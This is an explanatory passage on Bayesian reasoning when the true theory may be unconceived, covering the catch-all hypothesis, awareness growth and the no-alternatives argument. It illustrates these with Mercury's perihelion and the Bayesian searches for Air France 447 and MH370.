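where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit), and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Physicists already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

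Astronomers had considered several explanations and found good evidence against most of them, but they had not thought of the right one.

### When it is rational to rescue a theory

Proposing Vulcan was the same move that had just led to the discovery of Neptune, so it was not necessarily special pleading for Newton. Gershman (2019) argues in *How to Never Be Wrong* that it can be entirely rational to protect a central belief by giving up an auxiliary assumption. The prediction for an orbit depends on both Newton's law and the assumption that astronomers know about all the matter nearby, so an anomaly shows that at least one of the two is wrong. How much the credence in each should fall depends on how probable each was beforehand.

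Call Newton's law N and the assumption A, and suppose they are independent. If the anomaly does nothing except rule out the combination of both, the new credence in Newton's law is

P(N) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(N) × P(A))

Suppose an astronomer in 1845 was 95% confident in Newton's law but only 50% confident that there was no undiscovered planet beyond Uranus. After the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, confidence in the law falls to 90%, while confidence that there is no further planet falls to 5%, so it would be sensible to start looking for one. Now suppose an astronomer in 1908 had the same initial confidence in Newton's law, but the eclipse photographs had made it 95% probable that there was no unseen matter near the Sun. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit then reduces confidence in the law to 49%, because the unseen matter that could have reconciled the law with the orbit was already improbable.

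In both calculations, the astronomer assigns a 5% probability to Newton's law being wrong, without specifying what would replace it. If that probability had been zero, no anomaly could have reduced confidence in the law.

### Why a single hypothesis always comes out certain

Suppose someone considers only one hypothesis, H. Credences over the hypothesis space must add up to 1, so the prior of H is 1. The probability of the evidence is

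P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)

The second term is zero because P(not-H) is zero, which leaves P(E) = P(E | H). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 1 / P(E | H) = 1

If H starts with a probability of 1, the likelihood cancels out of Bayes' theorem and the probability stays at 1, whether H gave the evidence a 99% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. The only exception is evidence that H rules out completely, for which the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. A person who reasons this way may feel that the evidence has proved H, but the certainty was there from the start.

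A longer list does not remove the problem, because the credences on the list still add up to 1. Suppose the three main explanations of Mercury's orbit had invented priors of 60% for a planet, 30% for dust and 10% for a change in the law of gravity. Suppose also that the failed eclipse searches had a likelihood of 0.05 if there was a planet and 0.9 under the other two explanations. The credences become 8% for the planet, 69% for dust and 23% for the changed law. If Brown's results on the Moon were a hundred times less probable under the changed law than under the other two, dust rises to 90%, although it was not the true explanation. No observation favoured dust over an unlisted theory. Dust reached 90% because the evidence counted against the other two explanations, and the credence they lost had to stay on the list.

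If a new theory then appears, the rule has no way to add it. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, makes this point with general relativity. If the old theories already share a credence of 1, the new one has to start at 0, and no evidence can raise it. A strict Bayesian whose list of explanations ended with dust would have had to give Einstein's theory a credence of 0 in 1915 and ever after.

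### The catch-all hypothesis

One remedy is to leave some credence for theories nobody has proposed. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the explanations proposed so far is true. The catch-all makes the list of hypotheses complete and allows H to lose credence when H predicts badly.

Suppose H starts at 0.9 and the catch-all at 0.1, and that H gives the evidence a likelihood of only 0.01. The posterior of H is

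0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × x)

where x is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. The result depends almost entirely on x.

| Likelihood under the catch-all (x) | Posterior of H |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

So evidence that H made very improbable can leave the probability of H at 15% or raise it to 99%. Evidence counts against H only if it was more probable under the alternatives than under H, and here the alternatives are theories that no one has described.

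This is also why nobody knows x. The catch-all covers every unproposed theory, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each theory is if the catch-all is true. In 1859 one of those theories was general relativity, which makes an excess of 43 arcseconds almost certain. Others would have predicted 10 arcseconds, no excess, or a backward shift. Le Verrier could not have worked out the average without a list of the theories and their weights, and he needed a catch-all because he had no such list.

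Using the bare denial of a theory as its rival doesn't help, because the denial is too vague to test against the evidence, as "not guilty" was for the jurors. Ruhmkorff (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, gives the example of the theory that the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion across the sky. If that theory is false, nearby stars might or might not appear to shift during the year, depending on what is true instead.

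Shimony himself advised giving the catch-all no number. John Earman, discussing the idea in 1992, described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, so that each takes some of its credence and the theories already on the list keep theirs. This did not satisfy him, partly because later theories would have to start with less and less. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and every new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory gets about 1 in 10,000, only because nine others were proposed first. Earman also doubted that taking a share of an existing reserve describes a scientific revolution well, which can change what people regard as possible.

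### Adding a theory after the evidence is in

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turns Shimony's suggestion into a set of rules called open-minded Bayesianism. Its example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the safety rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a safe kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for an unsafe one. If the two were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the kitchen is unsafe is now 99.99997%.

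The inspector then wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, in which case every test would come out positive. The results have a likelihood of 1 under this hypothesis, 3,125 times their likelihood under an unsafe kitchen. With equal priors for the three hypotheses, contamination is 99.97% probable and an unsafe kitchen 0.03%. Even if contamination had a prior of only 1%, with the rest split equally between the other two, it would now be about 98% probable. The inspector was nearly certain that the kitchen was unsafe, and lost that near-certainty by thinking of another explanation, without testing another dish.

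Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for such cases, the inspector divides the catch-all's prior between the new hypothesis and a new catch-all. The old hypotheses keep the same probabilities relative to one another, so the inspector should still consider an unsafe kitchen about three million times as probable as a safe one. The inspector chooses the new prior as if the tests had not yet happened, then updates it on the results.

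The catch-all's own prior and likelihood remain unknown. One version of the theory leaves them as symbols in the algebra, so no posterior has a numerical value either. A simpler version states each probability on the supposition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The inspector can then say only that contamination is 99.97% probable *if* one of these three explanations is correct. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation and recommend using the simpler version in ordinary work, then bringing the catch-all back in when a new theory is proposed.

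Their approach also addresses an objection that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. He argued that, on the Bayesian account, Mercury's perihelion could not support general relativity. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than fifty years, so its probability in 1915 was already 1, and conditionalizing on something already certain changes nothing. Yet physicists regarded it as some of the best evidence for the theory. If we assign a prior as if the anomaly were not yet known, it does support the theory. Suppose dust could have produced any excess from 0 to 200 arcseconds with equal probability, and observers had measured an excess between 40 and 50. The probability of that result is 0.05 under the dust hypothesis and close to 1 under general relativity, which predicts 43, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favour of relativity.

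A prior chosen in hindsight may count the evidence twice, though, if the theorist already had that evidence in mind. This is a concern with Mercury because Einstein had tried an earlier version of the theory on the same problem in 1913. He got 18 arcseconds, and that failure was one of his reasons for abandoning it. People who set a prior for the 1915 theory today also know that it passed this test, and cannot easily ignore that.

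Another objection is that adding new hypotheses can undermine long-run accuracy. An ordinary Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis some credence from the start will, under fairly general conditions, eventually make accurate predictions. de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, shows that open-minded Bayesians keep this guarantee if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but can lose it if they never stop. The main danger is hypotheses invented after the data, because they can fit the data perfectly. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times. The hypothesis that it had to land in exactly the observed order has a likelihood of 1, compared with 1 in 1,024 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so a prior of just 0.1% is enough to raise it to about 50%. If someone keeps proposing such hypotheses, they can keep distorting the next prediction even when the true hypothesis has been on the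 list for years.

De Heide's repair is to limit the priors of new hypotheses and to treat each one as though it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the person's earlier credences did. Only later data can then support a hypothesis. But this would also mean that Mercury's orbit did not support general relativity. Support could only have come from new observations, such as the bending of starlight that British expeditions measured during the 1919 eclipse.

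### Should the old probabilities keep their ratios?

Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone considers a possibility for the first time. Wenmackers and Romeijn's requirement that old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities is a form of *reverse Bayesianism*, a norm that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. The norm is appealing because it changes existing beliefs as little as possible. Conditionalization also preserves the ratios between possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. In the inspector's case, thinking of contaminated strips gives her no obvious reason to favour a safe kitchen over an unsafe one.

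A new idea can support one old hypothesis more than another, which is a problem for reverse Bayesianism. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book, and you think it equally likely to be a novel or a collection of poems. It then occurs to you for the first time that your friend might have bought it at the poetry festival they attended last week. You would reasonably become more confident that it contains poems, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of the two probabilities to stay at 1 to 1. A defender can reply that you first drew a new distinction and then judged its relevance, and that the norm applies only to drawing the distinction. This reply saves the norm but narrows its scope. Romanovskiy, who offers other counterexamples, concludes that the norm has exceptions but can still serve as one step in a more general procedure for revising credences.

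*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives a more precise account of when the ratios should stay the same. A patient has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, which the patient did not know, and that tests have excluded one of them. If the patient splits C's probability equally between the variants and removes the excluded one, the probabilities become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as probable as B, because the news excluded no part of either, but C has become less probable relative to both.

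Piermont's rule requires a person to extend their old credences to the new possibilities and then conditionalize as usual. It does not settle how to divide C between its variants. In the extreme case, where the new information overlaps every possibility the person had in mind but fully contains none of them, the rule allows almost any new set of credences, provided that whatever had zero probability before still has zero. Piermont compares this to a paradigm shift. General relativity was arguably such a case, since it changed the accepted account of space and time as well as adding another possible cause of Mercury's motion.

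### Whether the unknown can have a probability

Many of these proposals avoid giving the catch-all a number, usually on the grounds that we cannot say what it contains, so we cannot tell how it relates to the evidence and have no basis for a credence in it. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) thinks this is unnecessary, because people can know useful things about a possibility without being able to describe it. If your friend loves experimental literature, you may have good reason to think that a wrapped book is neither a novel nor poetry, even if you have no idea what else it could be. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may likewise be confident that the right theory is still to come.

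Catch-alls are not the only hypotheses that are hard to assess. A person with no training in physics who hears of two candidate theories understands them no better than "something else". Standard Bayesianism also requires anyone who has a credence in a claim to have one in its denial. "Not a novel and not poetry" is a denial like "it will not rain", and de Canson sees no principled line between the two. On this view, awareness growth always means drawing finer distinctions. The person who first hears of short stories splits "something else" into short stories and whatever remains.

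This is persuasive about the catch-all's prior, at least where there is a track record. But the calculation with H at 0.9 already had a prior for the catch-all, and its result still ranged from 8.3% upwards because it lacked the probability of a particular measurement under theories not yet written. A history of failed theories may make it likely that Newton's will fail too, but we cannot infer from it how probable an excess of 43 arcseconds would then be. Romanovskiy argues that the catch-all should have neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood, and prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's version for that reason, but denies that everyone must always include a catch-all. De Canson does allow that some propositions are much harder to assess than others. The practical disagreement is therefore about what to do in the hard cases, where a rough number may mislead and giving none leaves H without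 an overall probability.

### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A more ambitious plan is to include every hypothesis from the start. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. In the basic scheme, a program of L binary digits has weight 2 to the power −L, so each additional digit halves the weight. A theory whose program is 100 digits longer than its rival's starts about 10³⁰ times less probable, but it can catch up if the data favour it by a factor of two a hundred times. Every computable theory starts with some credence, so evidence can raise the probability of any of them, including theories that no human has thought of.

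No one can carry out the calculation, however. Working out the exact weights would require knowing what every possible program eventually does, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine even whether any given program will stop. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes them by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous, and it matters a great deal when data are scarce.

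An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that more computing power would not remove this obstacle. Suppose a program reads a string of zeros and ones and gives a probability for the next digit. A second program can run the first and always output the digit to which the first gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, yet the first program never gives the correct next digit a probability above 50%, however many digits it reads. Every method that a computer can run therefore fails on some sequence that a computer can produce, and Solomonoff's prior avoids this only because no computer can compute it.

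The statisticians Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, make a looser version of this argument about scientific practice. A model works until it fails on some problem, and researchers replace it with one that handles that problem but later fails on another. No model in the series accounts for all the failures, and they conclude that no model can fully anticipate its successors. They call this a metaphor, borrowed from Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers, and it doesn't prove that any particular model will fail. But if they are right, researchers have to step outside the calculation from time to time to check whether the model fits, and what they do next is no longer conditionalization on a single set of starting credences.

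Such a check can reveal a problem that the posterior does not. The food inspector's posterior for an unsafe kitchen was almost 1, but the results had a probability of only 1 in 3,000 even on that hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn think people typically look for a new hypothesis because the data are improbable under every listed one. Low probability alone is not enough reason for suspicion, since any exact sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. The inspector had reason to be suspicious because other results, such as one positive test out of five, would have been far more probable if the kitchen was unsafe.

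### When failure to find a rival supports a theory

If there could always be a theory no one has thought of, it may seem that no amount of evidence could justify confidence in a known one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued something close to this for fundamental science. Stanford found that scientists repeatedly eliminated all the rivals they could think of and accepted the theory that was left, and that other scientists later proposed one that fitted the same evidence at least as well.

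Ruhmkorff puts the argument in Bayesian terms. When a theory is eliminated, its credence is redistributed among the others, including the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true theory is one no one has stated. If there is probably an unknown theory as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should have at least as much credence as the best known theory. Suppose each has 30%, and two other theories have 20% each. Eliminating those two leaves the best known theory and the catch-all at 50% each. No further elimination is possible, because it is hard to see what could count as evidence against a theory no one has stated.

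Ruhmkorff thinks this limit could be temporary. In his view, Stanford's history shows that people are bad at noticing rival theories when they exist, but not that rivals exist now. Evidence that few rivals remain could build up over generations, and might include long stability in a science despite vigorous attempts to replace its theories, agreement between separate fields, and institutions that fund unpopular ideas. Until then, he tentatively suggests, scientists may reasonably differ in how optimistic they are. Such evidence is hard to interpret. By 1859 Newton's theory had been stable for 170 years and astronomers had recently used it to predict a planet, but few people had been trying to replace it.

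Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for rivals can raise the probability of a theory. They make these assumptions:

- Scientists are uncertain how many suitable alternatives exist.
- The more alternatives there are, the less probable it is that the present theory is right.
- A search is less likely to fail if there are more alternatives, and more likely to fail if the problem is harder.
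- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- A failed search bears on the theory only through what it indicates about the number of alternatives.

Under these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives makes it more probable that few exist, and so supports the theory. This holds as long as the number of alternatives affects both the search's chance of success and how probable the theory is.

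The proof shows that a failed search for rivals makes a theory more probable, but not by how much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the theory has few rivals, in which case it is 80% likely to be right, and a 70% chance that it has many, in which case it is 10% likely to be right. Its overall probability is 31%. Suppose also that a search for rivals would fail 90% of the time if there were few. If it would also fail 60% of the time when there were many, because the problem is hard, then a failed search raises the theory's probability only to 37%. If it would fail just 10% of the time when there were many, the probability rises to 66%. So the argument is strong only when researchers would probably have found a rival if one existed.

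Scientists looking for a rival to Newtonian gravity probably would not have found Einstein's theory. It relied on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann described in a lecture in 1854 but that was not published until 1868, and on methods of calculation that mathematicians developed even later. A failed search would also not change the confidence of someone who was certain that every theory has unlimited rivals, because that person would already be sure how many rivals there are.

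Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, show how a real calculation might include unknown rival explanations. Supersymmetry proposes that every known kind of particle has a partner, which many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find. Grand unification, a related proposal, holds that three of the basic forces are aspects of a single force. If both are true, the strengths of the three forces should converge almost exactly at very high energies, and measurements pointing to this convergence are one reason to believe in both. Dawid and Wells estimate that such measurements would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if both ideas were false and nothing else explained the convergence.

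For each puzzling observation, they add a hypothesis that some unknown theory explains it, rather than using a single catch-all for all of them. The likelihood of each such hypothesis is 1 by definition, so only its prior is uncertain. Combining five of these hypotheses with four basic positions on supersymmetry and unification gives 128 theories. Without unknown explanations, the convergence favours the combination of supersymmetry and unification over the absence of both by 1,000 to 1. If there is a 10% chance of an unknown explanation, the ratio drops to about 10 to 1, and if the chance is 50%, to about 2 to 1.

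The priors for the unknown explanations still come from judgement. Dawid and Wells compare imaginary physicists who differ in how optimistic they are that scientists have already found most of the promising ideas. They conclude that both optimists and pessimists could reasonably have had substantial credence in supersymmetry before the collider started. The collider has found no partner particles, which in their model moderately reduces the optimists' credence and hardly changes the pessimists'.

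That result depends partly on how they treat the failed search. They give it a likelihood of 0.5 under supersymmetry, because they consider the versions of the theory that the search would have missed as probable in advance as the versions it would have found. The failed search can then at most halve the odds of supersymmetry, lowering a credence of 80% to 67%. Someone who gave the undetectable versions only a 10% chance, assuming supersymmetry is true, could cut the odds tenfold, lowering the same 80% to 29%.

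## Two searches for lost aircraft: conclusions that rest on an untested assumption

A failed search lowers the probability that the missing object is in the area searched. The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find the object if it was there, and that can depend on an assumption about the equipment or the accident. Searchers who treat such an assumption as certain will never doubt it, however many searches fail. The searches for Air France 447 and Malaysia Airlines 370 both relied on assumptions of this kind.

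### Where Air France 447 could have come down

Air France 447 disappeared over the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It had been reporting its position by satellite every ten minutes, last at 02:10 UTC, and its automatic maintenance messages stopped about four minutes later. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, calculated from this that the aircraft could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles (74 km) beyond its last known position. The wreck therefore had to be in a circle of about 17,000 km², on a deep and very uneven seabed.

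By July 2010 several searches had failed, and the BEA asked Metron, an American company, to turn all the available information into a probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) reports that Metron assigned a probability of 1 to the wreckage being inside the circle. If a piece of information gave some probability to places outside it, Metron removed that probability and scaled up the rest. This was reasonable, since the aircraft had only a few minutes to fly any further, but it meant that no search result could have raised the probability of a place outside the circle above zero.

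Within the circle, the prior was a mixture of three scenarios:

- The wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle (weight 0.35).
- The wreck was probably close to the last known position (weight 0.35). This scenario came from nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began.
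- The wreck was where the floating bodies seemed to have drifted from (weight 0.30). The analysts traced bodies recovered between 6 and 10 June backwards through estimates of the wind and currents.

The prior probability of any spot was the weighted average of its probabilities under the three scenarios. The analysts chose the weights by judgement after talking to the BEA, and gave the drift scenario less weight because the currents were so uncertain.

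The analysts later thought they should have used the drift data differently. The first two scenarios are rival accounts of how far the aircraft flew, but the bodies drifted whichever is right. The positions of the bodies are therefore evidence, and the analysts could have multiplied the average of the first two scenarios by the likelihood of that evidence. If the bodies could hardly have drifted from a particular spot, averaging leaves that spot with most of its probability, while multiplying reduces it to almost nothing.

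### How a failed search changes the map

The analysts represented the prior by 75,000 points, all with the same weight at first and more densely packed where the wreck was more probable. After each failed search they updated the weight of every point:

new weight = old weight × (1 − d) / (sum of old weight × (1 − d) over all points)

Here d is the probability that the search would have found a wreck at that point. The formula is Bayes' theorem, with 1 − d as the likelihood of finding nothing if the wreck is there. An unsearched point has a d of 0, so its weight rises when the weights of other points fall. The analysts applied the formula to four failed searches in turn.

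| Search | Dates | Chance of detection where the search covered the wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris | 1–6 June 2009 | at most 30% |
| Hydrophones listening for the flight recorders' beacons | 10 June–10 July 2009 | 77% |
| Sonar south of the last known position | August 2009 | 90% |
| Sonar, starting north and west of the last known position | April–May 2010 | 90% |

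The analysts chose the low figure for the first search as a precaution. Aircraft had taken almost six days to find any debris, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as the analysts assumed. They therefore allowed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for most of that time "for reasons unknown to us". This works like a catch-all hypothesis about the search instead of the location. It meant that a calculation the analysts did not fully trust could not reduce any point's weight by more than 30% before rescaling.

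The 2010 search began in a rectangle recommended by a group of oceanographers, who described it as a 95% confidence zone. They too had traced bodies and debris backwards, discarding paths that looked like outliers, but the wreck was not in the rectangle. When Metron repeated the drift calculation with more allowance for uncertainty, the possible crash sites spread far beyond the 40-mile circle, and the rectangle was in a very improbable part of the map. Stone and colleagues think that not planning the 2010 search in a Bayesian way delayed the discovery by up to a year. But the statistician Alan Welsh, in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), suggests that the teams' information and beliefs may have mattered more than their techniques.

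### The silent beacons

Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders had a beacon that should have started sending out sound pulses when it touched water. In June and July 2009, two ships towed hydrophones back and forth near the planned flight path. Their tracks were close enough together that any beacon in the area would be within 1,730 metres horizontally of a track, but the hydrophones detected no pulses from either beacon.

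The analysts assumed that a hydrophone within this range would detect a working beacon 90% of the time, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they were so close together that both would survive or both would fail, the chance was 72%. The analysts gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first, which made the overall figure 77%. A point within range of a hydrophone therefore kept 23% of its weight before rescaling.

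These figures imply a 16% chance that both beacons had failed. *In Search of AF 447* (Stone, 2011) reports that data from earlier crashes suggested this was very unlikely, but the analysts still had doubts. They drew a second map on the assumption that neither beacon had worked, which restored the probability that places near the centre of the circle had lost because of the silence.

The next search began near the centre on 25 March 2011. On 2 April, after about a week of searching, sonar images from an underwater drone showed what looked like a field of debris, and photographs the next day confirmed that it was the aircraft. The wreck lay 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, at a depth of 3,900 metres.

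According to the distances in the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), a hydrophone had already passed about 2,350 metres from the wreck on 22 June 2009 and about 2,000 metres from it the next day, measured in a straight line through the water. It stayed within 2,500 metres for half an hour each time, and an operator could in theory have heard a signal. Only one beacon was still attached to its recorder. Stone and colleagues report that this beacon gave no signal even with a full battery, and conclude that both beacons had probably failed. The BEA is more cautious, because an examination two years later could not establish the beacons' condition just after the crash. The ships had not kept the raw sound recordings, so nobody could check them later for a faint signal.

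Metron's analysts disagree about which map guided the successful search. Stone and colleagues say that the BEA used the first, which allowed for some chance of beacon failure. But one of those colleagues, Keller (2015), says in the conference talk *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* that the BEA chose the second, which the BEA's own report reprints. Either way, the searchers excluded areas that sonar had already covered but not areas where the hydrophones had detected nothing. Welsh considers this decision crucial, because the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the silence as proof that it was somewhere else.

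### What the silence implied about the beacons

A simplified example shows how beliefs about where a wreck is and whether its beacons work affect each other. Suppose the wreck has a 60% chance of being in area A and a 40% chance of being in area B. A ship listens throughout A, where it would detect working beacons 90% of the time, and hears nothing. If the beacons were certain to work, the weight of A would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 and the weight of B would stay at 0.4, so the probability of A would be 0.06/0.46, or 13%.

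Now suppose there was a 25% chance that the beacons had failed, wherever the wreck was. There are four possibilities to update.

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, beacons working | 0.45 | 0.1 | 7.6% |
| In A, beacons failed | 0.15 | 1 | 25.2% |
| In B, beacons working | 0.30 | 1 | 50.4% |
| In B, beacons failed | 0.10 | 1 | 16.8% |

Adding the first two rows gives a 33% chance that the wreck is in A, instead of 13%. Adding the second and fourth rows gives a 42% chance that the beacons failed, up from 25%, even though no one has examined a beacon.

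Suppose a second search, this time of B by sonar, also finds nothing. Sonar does not depend on the beacons and would find the wreck 90% of the time if it were there. The probability that the wreck is in A rises to 83%, and the probability that the beacons failed to 68%. Someone who had been certain that the beacons worked would put A at only 60%, and would still be certain that they worked.

The table is a *joint distribution*, meaning it gives a probability to every combination of location and beacon condition. Stone and colleagues accept that using one would have been better than drawing two maps. In the example, two separate maps would put the probability of A at 13% if the beacons worked and 60% if they failed, without showing how much to trust either. The joint distribution gives the first map a weight of 58% and the second 42%, so the weighted average probability of A is 33%.

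It would also have prevented an error that can arise when ships pass the same place more than once. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range. The BEA's distances and depths put the wreck within range of two paths, so its location would have kept only about 5% of its weight. But if the crash had destroyed both beacons, they would have been silent on every pass. The analysts estimated a 16% chance of this, so the location should have kept at least 16% of its weight however many times the ships passed. The medical patient who treats a repeat of the same test as independent evidence makes the same mistake.

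Welsh's broader criticism is that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that someone has put into it. For example, the analysts treated their scenario weights as fixed numbers, although the weights were judgements. Welsh does not think anyone can or should include every uncertainty, but he thinks people should remember what they have treated as certain. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that the method needs careful use, but argues that the search required subjective judgements in any case and that classical statistics has no framework for including them. On the beacons, he repeats that a joint distribution would have been better, and adds that it would have given the probability that they had failed.

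The 75,000 points on the map differed in location but relied on many of the same assumptions, including the 40-mile limit and the idea that the wreckage had sunk straight to the bottom. Comparing the points could not test an assumption they all shared. The improbability of the results as a whole is a better warning sign, as it was with the food inspector's five positive tests. In the two-area example, someone who was sure the beacons were working would have put the chance of both searches failing at only 10%.

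### The map for MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014, on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Air traffic controllers lost it about 40 minutes after take-off. Military radar showed that it had turned back across Malaysia, but lost it too about an hour later. For the next six hours the only traces of the flight were brief exchanges with a communications satellite, most of them automatic and about an hour apart.

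None of these messages gave the aircraft's position. Davey, Gordon and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370*, explain how Australian defence scientists estimated it from the timing and radio frequency of the signals. The time a signal took to arrive indicated how far the aircraft was from the satellite, which placed it on a large ring on the Earth's surface. The frequency depended partly on the aircraft's speed and direction. The timing alone fitted a route north or south, but the frequency during an unanswered telephone call showed that the aircraft was by then heading roughly south.

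The team started from the military radar data and used a computer to generate many possible flight paths, with turns and changes of speed at random times. They weighted each path by how well it predicted the satellite measurements. The ends of the paths formed a probability map of where the aircraft was at 00:19 UTC, when it sent its last message. The possible positions lay along an arc in the southern Indian Ocean.

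They tested the method on six other flights whose positions they knew, using ten different selections of the satellite data for each. In all 60 tests, the aircraft was inside the region that the method gave an 85% probability of containing it. A perfectly calibrated method would be expected to do this in about 51 tests, so if anything, the method slightly overstated the uncertainty. But tests on the same flight tended to give similar results, so the 60 tests are weaker evidence than tests on 60 separate flights would have been.

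These tests could not check the last step in turning the map into a search area on the seabed, which was to estimate how far MH370 travelled after 00:19. The other aircraft were flying normally, whereas MH370 was still in the air at that time but had probably run out of fuel. In simulations, an aircraft that nobody was controlling usually hit the sea within 15 nautical miles of where its descent began. On the accident investigators' advice, the team treated every spot within 15 miles as equally likely and made the probability fall away beyond that. A pilot at the controls could have glided about 100 miles, which Davey and colleagues say would make the search zone "very much larger". They tried many other changes to the model, but only the assumption about the descent and the assumed range of speeds made a significant difference to the map.

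### What repeated failure implies

In November 2015 the planned search area was about 100,000 km², roughly six times the size of the Air France circle. *Map Shows Latest MH370 Search as Operation Resumes* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that by January 2017 searchers had scanned more than 46,300 square miles (120,000 km²) of seabed without finding the wreck. The private company Ocean Infinity searched in 2018 and also found nothing. It began another search in 2025, and AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reports that the latest phase ended on 23 January 2026 without finding the aircraft.

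Malaysia has since extended the company's contract to 30 June 2027. About half of the new 15,000 km² area remained to be searched at that point (ABC News, *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive*, 2026). The search resumed on 6 December 2026 and will continue intermittently for a total of 60 days (Gartland, *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370*, 2026).

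In July 2015 a piece of wing washed up on Réunion, and investigators later confirmed that it came from MH370. The find supports the conclusion that the aircraft crashed in the Indian Ocean, but does little to narrow down where. Davey and colleagues used records of drifting buoys to estimate how likely debris from each part of the search area was to reach Réunion in 508 days. The likelihoods were so similar that the probability map shifted only very slightly north.

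The failed searches have several possible explanations. The sonar may have passed over the wreck without detecting it, although Davey and colleagues think this highly unlikely except in small gaps in the coverage. The wreck may be in a part of the map that had a low probability. Or an assumption behind the map may be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how a failed search affects all three. Suppose the investigators were 80% confident that no one was controlling the descent, in which case there was a 90% chance that the wreck was in the search zone. If a pilot glided the aircraft instead, the chance was only 30%. Suppose also that sonar would detect a wreck in the zone 95% of the time. When the search finds nothing, the probability of a controlled glide rises from 20% to 55%. There is a 15% chance that the wreck is in the zone and the sonar missed it, and a 31% chance that the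 descent was uncontrolled but ended outside the zone.

Someone who had been certain of an uncontrolled descent would instead think it 31% likely that the sonar had missed the wreck and 69% likely that the wreck was outside the zone, somewhere an uncontrolled descent could have reached. They might sensibly search the zone again or extend its edges, but no result would lead them to consider the more distant places that only a glide could reach. Davey and colleagues did not claim such certainty, and wrote that the zone might need to grow if the descent had been unlike those they considered.

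Repeated failures can also make the remaining places look more promising than they are. Malaysia's transport ministry describes the present search area as the one with the highest probability of containing the aircraft. That could be true even if the probability is low. Suppose a map divides part of the ocean into ten equally probable zones, and searches of nine of them, each with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck if it is there, have found nothing. If the wreck must be in one of the ten, the last zone now has a probability of 53%. If there was originally a 10% chance that it was in none of them, the last zone has a probability of only 33%, and there is a 37% chance that the wreck is outside all ten. The last zone may still be the best place to look, because the area outside the map could be enormous.

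The discovery of Air France 447 did not prove that Metron's prior was right. The wreck's position was about nine times as probable under the scenario drawn from earlier accidents as under the one that treated every part of the circle as equally likely. That is good evidence for the first over the second, but other priors would have led searchers to the same place. In *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, Ollitrault, Colin de Verdière and colleagues ask why the oceanographers' rectangle had missed. In autumn 2010, months before the discovery, the group proposed searching within 20 nautical miles of the last known position, a smaller circle that did contain the wreck.

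The failure to find MH370 also does not refute the rule for updating. In the glide example, an investigator who followed the rule would have given the search about a one in four chance of failing, and after it failed would have thought a glide more likely than not.

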